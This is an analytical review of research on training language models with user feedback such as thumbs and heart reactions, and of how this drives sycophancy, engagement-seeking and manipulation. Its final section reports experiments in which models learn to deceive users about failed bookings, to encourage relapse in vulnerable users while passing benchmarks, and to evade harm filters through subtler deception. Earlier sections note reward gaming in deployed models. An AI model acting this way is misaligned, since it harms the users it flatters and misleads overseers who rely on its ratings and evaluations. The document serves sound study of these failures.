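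Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 30% of the public believes a myth, and believers choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time while everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. Independent raters drawn from the public then choose agreement 35% of the time (log-odds of −0.62). But the people who state the myth in a prompt are all believers, so when they rate the replies they receive, they choose agreement 70% of the time (log-odds of +0.85). A reward model would learn to reward correcting the myth if it were trained on the independent raters' choices, but endorsing it if it were trained on the believers' own ratings.

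Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. Comparing existing datasets won't settle it, because they also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters. A fair test would show the same pairs of replies to the person who wrote the prompt and to independent raters, then calculate B for each group. A developer with a panel of paid users could run this test cheaply. The result would matter a great deal for thumbs data, since almost every click comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

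Good evidence shows that people like being told they were right, even about their own conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit cases, where the human baseline was zero because of how the posts were selected, and in 47% of the cases involving potentially harmful acts.

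The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points, although it reads like a relative increase. On the general requests, where the results section gives 48 instead of 49, people affirmed the user 39% of the time. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at 58%, while an increase of 48 points would put them at 87%, more than twice the human rate. The chart labels each bar with its difference from the human baseline. It does the same for the Reddit posts, where the human baseline is zero and a relative increase would be undefined. The Decoder, a technology news site, also describes the bars as percentage points, from 38 for the lowest model to 55 for the highest.

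Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight turns. Participants who got the sycophantic version rated its replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it. These percentages are relative to the other group's average rating on a seven-point scale. They also became more convinced that they had been right. Those who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic model were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict.

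One of the experiments also varied tone independently of content, so that some participants read warm, human-like replies and others read neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality, while endorsement did. This makes it less likely that users rate sycophantic replies higher only because they sound friendlier. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, so asking users to rate honesty would not necessarily remove the bias.

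The experiments don't give an estimate of B, because each participant saw only one kind of reply and never chose between two. They also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The researchers found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as endorsement. A tactful reply that accepted part of the user's case might have been rated closer to the endorsing one. Rated quality rose less in the live chats about real conflicts than in the imagined ones, but the formats differ too much for this to count against the author-coupling conjecture. The live chats lasted eight turns, which gave participants more to judge than whether the model took their side.

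### What thumbs reward in real conversations

Clicks from real users provide evidence that experiments with recruited participants cannot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the user's beliefs, values or actions might be drifting from reality or from what the user cared about. They call this disempowerment potential and divide it into three kinds. In the first, the conversation may distort what the user believes, for instance by confirming a persecution theory. In the second, the user hands a moral judgment to the model. In the third, the user hands over a personal decision or action, for instance by sending a partner a message exactly as the model wrote it.

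An automated classifier screened more than 500,000 user-rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 for these patterns. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. This difference held across subject areas, so it is not just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

The classifier also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average in conversations where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the model's words or judgment in ways that didn't reflect their own values. This is probably because users often express regret in the second kind of conversation. For example, some sent a message the model had drafted and came back to complain that it hadn't sounded like them. People who have adopted a false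 belief usually don't know it, so a thumbs-down is much less likely to record a delusion the user still holds than a mistake the user has noticed.

Disempowerment potential differs from sycophancy. A user who asks for a complete breakup script and gets one may click thumbs-up because the model did as asked, without any flattery. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The users who click are also not a random sample. The finding is good evidence that thumbs ratings don't reliably penalise these conversations, but weaker evidence that flattery caused the approval.

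Anthropic's preference model did not show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of N. Choosing from more replies changed the share of disempowering picks very little. The grader was noisy and the prompts were designed to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how the preference model behaves on ordinary traffic. It is still a reason to test the trained preference model as well as the raw ratings. Combining several kinds of data may dilute a bias in one of them without adding any pressure against it.

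### Users who notice and leave

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users complained that every answer began with praise. Some tested the model by proposing deliberately weak business ideas or putting the same question to another chatbot. Others used custom instructions to curb the flattery, skipped the compliments, moved to a competitor or stopped using AI for anything personal. One abandoned a project after realising that the model's encouragement had been indiscriminate.

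But opinion was divided. The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophantic behaviour and 10% expressed positive ones, often from people who valued validation during grief, trauma or loneliness. They found posts by searching for terms related to sycophancy and matched the words in them against lists, so the estimates are weak evidence about users in general. They do suggest that people who object to flattery are a non-negligible group, and that some of them know how to detect it.

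When users who dislike flattery leave, ratings can improve while the product gets worse. Suppose 60 of 100 users like a flattering model and click thumbs-up, while the other 40 dislike it and click thumbs-down. If half of the critics leave, approval rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. The same happens if they stay but stop rating. The next reward model then learns from users who are more easily flattered on average, and its mixed-pair statistic rises even if the replies stay the same. Custom instructions make the ratings even harder to interpret, because users who ask for criticism get different replies from those who don't.

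A team can check for this by fixing the group of users at the start. In an A/B test, it would count everyone assigned to each version, including those who later left or stopped rating, and compare departures and ratings. It could also pay a random sample of users to rate mixed pairs, so the estimate of B does not depend on who happens to click. Short tests may still miss the effect, because users who enjoy flattery for a week could tire of it after three months.

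### The condition of paid raters

Replacing volunteers with paid raters avoids some of this selection, but their working conditions may introduce another bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Some annotators spend their days on violent or abusive material, under time pressure and with little help. If the strain changes which replies they prefer, the reward model will learn a preference they might not have had when rested.

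They have no data yet to support their proposal, and they do not claim that this has happened to any particular model. Their arithmetic shows why the effect would be hard to see. Suppose that 20% of the ratings come from strained raters, who choose the validating reply 15 percentage points more often. The overall preference for that reply rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap rises by 0.12. Adding more raters does not remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction.

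Shared working conditions make a shift in raters' votes even harder to detect. Raters who work for the same contractor on the same material may change together, so their votes are not independent. If raters are in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ between members, and each casts one vote, the effective number of independent votes is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of the estimated preference rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, which is large enough to hide a three-point shift. High agreement between raters would not be reassuring, since they might agree because they are under the same strain.

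Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe an audit that outsiders can run on a finished model. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, and samples at least five replies to each. The measures include how early a reply validates the user and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that redirect the user towards help or a solution. If strained raters shaped the model, strong validation should be concentrated in the replies to distressed users, whereas a model that developers had merely made warmer would be warmer across all four categories.

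That test alone cannot identify the cause. A company might deliberately train its model to be gentler with people in distress, which could produce the same result. The planned pilot, on three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3, is meant only to check whether the measures work. The audit also measures emotional validation more than agreement with false beliefs, so a high score would not necessarily mean the model is sycophantic.

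Developers can test this better than outsiders because they can record who rated what and when. They could mix a fixed set of agreeing and correcting replies into the normal workload, randomly assign the items to the beginning or end of a shift, and calculate B separately for the two periods. A rise in B over the shift, especially after a run of distressing material, would be direct evidence that the raters' condition affects the reward. Ordinary fatigue could produce a similar rise, since checking a false claim takes more effort than accepting it. The comparison should therefore include shifts of the same length with only neutral material.

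## Deciding how much user approval should count

After testing a feedback signal, a team has to decide whether to train on it and how much weight to give it relative to the other rewards. The most detailed public evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who trained Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, on heart reactions. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then tested all three on real users.

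### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues argue that paid raters are a poor substitute for users. Raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on their choices learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. This criticism is fair, since a rater can't easily judge whether a draft message to someone's landlord strikes the right tone. But it doesn't show that users' heart reactions capture what raters miss, and they may not.

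The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive, and associated with long-term satisfaction, which it measured by second-week retention. Users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the rate of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts the user sent that day.

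These associations are weak. If 30% of users would return anyway, 8% higher odds raise that to 31.6%. Ten points is also a large difference for a reaction that appears on one message in a thousand. The regression also doesn't show that earning a heart causes users to return, since people who liked the product from the start may both give more hearts and return more often.

### A model that predicts hearts

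Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and whether the reply got a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate, because the raw data would have given a classifier very few to learn from. The resulting score can rank replies, but it is not the actual chance of a heart.

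On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model achieved an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a random reply that got a heart above a random reply that didn't 85% of the time. But the two replies usually come from different conversations. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and at the end of chats, so a classifier can do well just by recognising the type and stage of a conversation. Reinforcement learning compares replies to the same prompt, so these cues can't distinguish between them.

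Nie and colleagues later found this kind of shortcut in the click predictors for Meta's social chatbots. The ratio of positive to negative clicks differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a predictor could predict clicks from the use rather than the reply. The predictors also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Han and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on single replies can learn to compare them. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it as accepted or rejected. Accuracy at picking the better reply fell by only 3% compared with ordinary training on pairs. However, the random choice made the prompt useless for predicting the label, so the classifier had to judge the reply. With real hearts, the prompt can help predict the label,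 so the result is less reassuring for classifiers trained on them.

### What each weight bought

All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0%, 9% or 23% of the total. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so on the prompts assigned to hearts, the helpfulness score apparently didn't lower the reward for a charming but useless reply.

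For the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the heart rates from this test with measurements of the models' behaviour.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
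| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | baseline | about half | about half |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 28% rise was only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. More than 99.8% of messages got no heart from either version, so the figure doesn't directly measure how most people felt.

The smaller increase is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may give many hearts. If this clustering raised the variance by as little as 17%, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% increase would stay significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

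Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every reply's score would change the percentages but none of the predicted choices. The score differences are more informative. A gap of 0.07 points means raters would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 points means they would prefer it about 56% of the time. These are a reward model's estimates on a fixed set of prompts, not judgments by users in the live test. Some of the loss may also come from training effort going to hearts instead of helpfulness.

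### Farewells and missing questions

Users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A good conversation probably leads to both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learns only the correlation. Training on its scores therefore encouraged farewells even when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the version trained with the highest weight on those scores said goodbye turn after turn.

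The drop in follow-up questions probably has the same cause. A reply that ends with a question invites another message, so it is rarely the last in the conversation, where hearts are most common. Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in thumbs data, where users tended to ignore early clarifying questions and reward the final answer, so the predictors favoured long answers over questions. This matters for sycophancy because asking a question is often how an assistant finds out that a plan rests on a mistake. An assistant that never asks how a café owner arrived at their sales forecast is less likely to correct an error in it.

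Han and colleagues considered a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance and saw obvious reward hacking only at 0.3, but much of the unwanted change had already happened at 0.1. Farewells had risen by about 60% of their total increase and follow-up questions had halved, while hearts had risen by only about a third of theirs. A team that stops only when transcripts become absurd will miss changes like these.

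Farewells explain little of the extra approval, though. Even if each added "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, the rise in farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their length barely changed, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Endorsement may also have contributed, but Han and colleagues did not measure it. When Cheng and colleagues varied endorsement and warmth of tone separately, only endorsement raised the rated quality of replies.

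### Warmer replies and factual errors

The heart model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Users give hearts to answers they believe are correct, which can include convincing false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the signal was probably useful only for improving tone and style. That would be safe if changing a model's tone didn't affect its accuracy.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports an experiment on five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

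The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. On plain questions, their error rate was higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.) When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Most of that increase appeared even when there was no belief to agree with, so agreement with the user accounts for only part of the problem. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness.

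A control experiment makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the errors. The researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Differences in length also explained little of the errors. The rewriting may have changed more than warmth, for example by removing caveats, and the team checked only 50 of the rewritten replies by hand. Still, telling unmodified models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

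The study trained models to imitate example replies, not on user feedback, so it does not show that training on hearts raises error rates. Meta's helpfulness reward may have protected accuracy, or the heart reward may have favoured a kind of cheerfulness that harms accuracy less. No published measurement settles this. But the result undermines the assumption that rewarding tone does not affect accuracy. It also shows that standard benchmarks can miss the damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which dropped 8.6 points in general knowledge.

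### Predicting approval is not the same as showing benefit

Han and colleagues' best argument for the heart model is that it predicts what users will do. They used it to score ten earlier versions of Meta AI on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

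The prediction seems good. Ten models is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80. However, none of the ten had been trained directly on hearts, and a score that works for ordinary models may fail once training exploits its errors. For the two versions that Meta trained on hearts, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live increases of 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions lie within the confidence intervals, so this is at most weak evidence of exploitation.

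The larger problem is that even predicting hearts perfectly doesn't show that people are better off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested appeal and benefit separately. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activations to vary how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how much humour, simulated emotion and personal interest in the user it showed. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks.

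In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions steered the other way. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never found them more helpful, and after four weeks their emotional and social health was not discernibly better. Yet they felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. This is a serious objection to using retention as evidence of benefit, because people may come back to something they enjoy less and gain nothing from. Relationship-seeking is close to the bubbly manner that users rewarded with hearts, though it is not the same as sycophancy.

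Engagement signals have been used for longer than hearts. Chai, an app for talking to fictional characters and companions, ran an early experiment. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on users' behaviour. The app used these models for best-of-N selection, usually with N = 4, which made conversations up to 70% longer without retraining the chatbot.

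Irvine and colleagues also compared the effects of selecting for different behaviours. Selecting for replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 24% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12%. Selecting for replies that users didn't ask to regenerate made conversations only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Combining the two raised retention by 30%. So conversation length was a poor guide even to whether people came back, which was the company's commercial goal. The chatbot is far weaker than current ones, and the researchers measured neither accuracy nor well-being.

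Hearts favoured replies that ended conversations, while Chai's continuation signal favoured replies that prolonged them. Adding a continuation reward might have fixed Meta's problem with farewells, but conversations can be long for bad reasons. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being later, although the associations are small and do not establish cause.

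### Sweeping the weight

In a weight sweep, a team trains otherwise identical models with different weights on one reward. Meta's trial is a small sweep, and its results suggest ways to design a better one. Before seeing any results, the team should write down what extra approval is supposed to achieve and which losses it will not accept. Otherwise, a 28% rise in hearts can make a fall in helpfulness look tolerable.

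Some problems will show up before training. Nie and colleagues compare features such as length, emojis and stock phrases between high-scoring and low-scoring replies. A check like this on Meta's heart data would have flagged "bye". The team can also run a best-of-N preview, using the proposed reward to pick the best of 2, 4, 8 and 16 replies and counting how often the selected replies agree with a false belief or end the conversation. If agreement rises steeply with N, training is unlikely to go better.

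The sweep should include zero and several small weights, such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Meta's lowest weight above zero had already halved follow-up questions, so the trial can't show whether a smaller one would have been harmless. Training the zero-weight version twice, with different random seeds, shows how much the measures vary by chance. Another run that gives the extra weight to helpfulness instead of hearts would help separate dilution from harm caused by the hearts themselves. Each of Meta's runs took 256 high-end processors one to two days, so a team with less computing power might do most of the sweep on a smaller model and confirm the chosen weight on the full one.

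Extrapolating from one weight to another is risky. At a weight of 0.1, the odds of a reply containing "bye" were 2.8 times the baseline. If the log-odds had risen in proportion to the weight, as the reweighting formula implies for a fixed reward gap, about 14% of replies would have contained it at 0.3, but only 2.8% did. The same method slightly underestimates the loss of helpfulness, predicting 0.21 points when the actual loss was 0.25.

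The team should test every version on questions where the model's answers vary, including some in which the user is sad or upset, and measure its accuracy and how often it agrees with false beliefs. The team needs about 3,800 independent replies per version to detect a rise in agreement from 10% to 12% with 80% power, far fewer than the million prompts Meta needed to measure hearts. An automated judge that wasn't used in training should grade the replies, and people should check a sample of its grades.

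The team should also track how often ordinary behaviours occur, including those nobody expects to change. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' responses and partly on the edits the model makes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't be penalised. They noticed because they were monitoring how often it edited code. A team should set limits on changes in both directions, since Meta's model asked too few questions and Cursor's asked too many.

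### When to stop

Training should stop, or return to an earlier checkpoint, as soon as the model crosses any limit, even if approval is still rising. After their twelfth version went wrong, Nie and colleagues added a warning based on win rates. A reward model trained on user traffic had scored that version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations had done so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60%, keeps it below 65%, and treats a large gap between the two reward models' win rates as a sign of over-optimisation.

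The 65% limit is based on one obvious failure and a handful of successful versions of one product, so other teams should find their own limits. It also applies to each release separately. If four releases in a row each win 60% of comparisons with the one before, and the gains in score add up, the last would beat the original about 84% of the time. A team should therefore compare every candidate with a fixed early version as well as with its predecessor. Because the limit was designed to protect engagement, a model could become more sycophantic without reaching it.

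Versions that stay within the limits can go to a small live test, which should last longer than Meta's usual seven days because most of the initial appeal in Kirk and colleagues' trial had worn off by the fourth week. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. The team could ask a random sample of users a month later whether they had acted on the advice and would do so again. Their answers would still be opinions, and some users would not yet have discovered a mistake, but the pleasure of the conversation would have faded.

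If several weights pass, the team should choose the smallest one that brings the intended benefit, even if a larger one would produce more hearts. If the only advantage over the zero-weight version is more hearts, the weight should stay at zero. Hearts can still help identify conversations that people should review, or serve as a minor score for ranking candidate replies, which is how Nie and colleagues use them.

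## How models learn to manipulate the people who rate them

A user's rating depends on what they know and how they feel when they give it, and a model's reply can change both. Meta trained a model on users' heart reactions, and the model overused "bye", which didn't mislead anyone. But an assistant that hides a failed booking gets a better rating because the user doesn't know the booking failed.

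In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users to test how far models can learn to manipulate their raters.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and a second copy of the Llama model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. (GPT-4o-mini did this in the setting about risky actions, where Llama's ratings were not realistic enough.)

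In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both. They then used the updated model to produce conversations for the next round, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. They trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, as real users mark them when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

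In the therapy setting, users described an urge to drink, gamble or steal and made clear that they wanted to give in to it. They gave high ratings to replies that supported this, and the model learned to encourage them. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

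In the booking setting, the user asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The trained model instead claimed that the booking had succeeded, kept asking for details as if there had been no error, or questioned the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

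Users in the third setting were deciding whether to do something risky, such as gamble online or skip a medicine. Another model estimated how likely the reply was to make them do it. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The trained model learned to leave out the risks. For example, it told a transplant patient who disliked the side effects of an anti-rejection drug that missing one dose probably wouldn't matter. This setting is unrealistic, since the harmful choice is always pleasant, but it shows that training can reward a reply for changing what the user does.

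In the political setting, the model inferred the user's views from a question and agreed with them. It was already sycophantic before training, but afterwards it endorsed even extreme positions, including political violence.

The original model's replies were mostly unproblematic, apart from some of its advice on risky actions, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds. The reweighting formula implies that training cannot reinforce a reply the model never produces, so the change was probably gradual. Some ordinary replies were slightly more permissive than others and got better ratings, so the next round started from a slightly more permissive model. The team got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and in early experiments with a different training method.

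### Harming only the users who reward it

In these first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful or deceptive replies could lead them to give positive feedback. This assumption is fair for bookings, where no user could see the error, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to approval of a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with populations in which as few as 2% of users were gameable.

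The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while replying appropriately to nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart because each message came with notes about the user, much like those from a commercial chatbot's memory feature. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

To demonstrate the effect, the researchers wrote two versions of a chef called Mateo that differed only in whether the notes described him as independent or gullible. Both versions sent the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. The model suggested that the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife needed to be more submissive.

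Nobody has to intend this for it to happen. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises the rating by a points with a gameable user and lowers it by b points with anyone else. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see about them. Encouragement then raises the average rating if

q × a > (1 − q) × b.

If a and b are equal, q has to be above 50% for harmful encouragement to raise the average. When the model has no information about individual users, q is only 2%, so harmful encouragement would lower the average. But suppose a certain trait appears in the notes of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Then 65% of users with that trait are gameable, so training favours harmful encouragement only for users with the trait.

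The trait doesn't have to be related to vulnerability. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the team replaced the description of character with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. (Outsiders could plant such a cue on purpose through dishonest ratings.)

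Other versions removed the notes. When the users' opening messages were only subtly different, the model had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but could do so after a second. When the openings were identical, it had to rely on what the user wrote next and made more mistakes. In that version, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

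These follow-ups don't show that a subtle cue is enough for a model to target gameable users when only 2% of users are gameable. The inequality suggests that targeting them would be harder, because a rarer group needs a more reliable cue to bring q above the threshold. The 2% result depended on explicit descriptions of character. In the version published in 2025, Williams and colleagues added that the incentive to target users depends partly on how easily the model can identify them.

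### Why averages hide the harm

If 2% of users are gameable and a model gives harmful replies to 90% of them, only 1.8% of conversations are harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 16% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and otherwise will probably see one or two that look like isolated mistakes. Average satisfaction won't reveal the problem either, because the users who receive the harmful replies are pleased with them.

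Public benchmarks are even less likely to detect the behaviour, because their prompts don't contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two tests from SycophancyEval and one test of toxic language. A higher score is worse on all three.

| Model | Swayed by user's opinion | Biased feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
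| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on every test. The booking model's scores didn't change, although it had learned to deceive users about failed bookings. This is partly because the tests don't measure that kind of deception, since a model can hide an error without agreeing with anyone's false belief. Despite these scores, the harmful behaviour spread beyond the situations used in training. For example, the model trained on risky actions consistently claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

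A better test would use conversations like those in training, including the notes about users, and report results separately for different kinds of user. Usually only the developer has such conversations, which makes this kind of manipulation particularly hard for outsiders to find.

The team also prompted a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its private thoughts before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one case, it recommended a small dose of methamphetamine to a restaurant owner who had been off the drug for three days, so that he could keep his job and so that he would keep coming back to therapy. Openly self-serving reasons like the second were less common, so a monitor that searched only for stated bad intentions would miss most cases. The reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced the replies, because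 training had never used written reasoning and the prompt pressed the model unusually hard to explain its motives.

### Why filtering and safety training helped so little

Williams and colleagues first tried adding public safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it greatly improved the therapy model's benchmark scores, which ended up better than the original model's. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked. The safety data probably taught the model to behave well on ordinary prompts, like those in the benchmarks.

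The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully, even if users had rated them highly. The team tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cut-off at 2. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

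In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When one user asked for a film festival pass, the model dwelt on how tiring subtitles can be and never mentioned the booking error. The filter missed this subtler deception even though it could see the error message and had explicit instructions that hiding it was deceptive. This is arguably worse than the original problem, because a traveller will eventually discover that a hotel has no reservation for them, but someone who has been talked out of a trip may never find out that they were misled.

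In therapy and politics, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies. The conversations that remained were much less harmful than the model's average output, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from these borderline cases. A plausible explanation is that the model extrapolated. Suppose replies scoring 2 on the harm scale get better ratings than replies scoring 1, and the filter removes everything above 2. In every remaining comparison, the more harmful reply gets the better rating, and no example shows the model where to stop. Using the rejected conversations as negative examples, which should supply that limit, didn't solve the problem either.

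The filter removed a large share of conversations in most settings. A developer who sees this should question the reward itself, because the filter doesn't change users' preference for permissive replies.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

The study by Williams and colleagues is open to the objection that all its users were simulated. They reply that these users don't have to resemble the average person, because a model can learn to manipulate even if only a small minority of users are susceptible. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such models to vulnerable people would be expensive and ethically doubtful. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators. They expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will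 judge its reply.

The argument about minorities is convincing within its scope. At least one user in fifty very likely rewards a harmful reply at some point. Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave conversations with potential for disempowerment a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so such ratings do exist.

But real feedback differs from the simulation in quantity and consistency. The simulated users rated every reply, whereas Meta AI's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. At that rate, a million messages produce 1,000 hearts, and a 2% minority that clicked as often as everyone else would give only about 20 of them. A popular product collects far more than a million messages, so scarcity might only delay the learning. In most settings, the simulated user was also a copy of the model in training, so some of the gain may have come from quirks of Llama's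 ratings that people don't share.

Williams and colleagues also mention that two of the best-known cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companies that had publicly described optimising for user feedback. One was Chai, which had used its engagement models to select replies. These cases are a reason for caution, but they don't establish that the optimisation caused the harmful replies.

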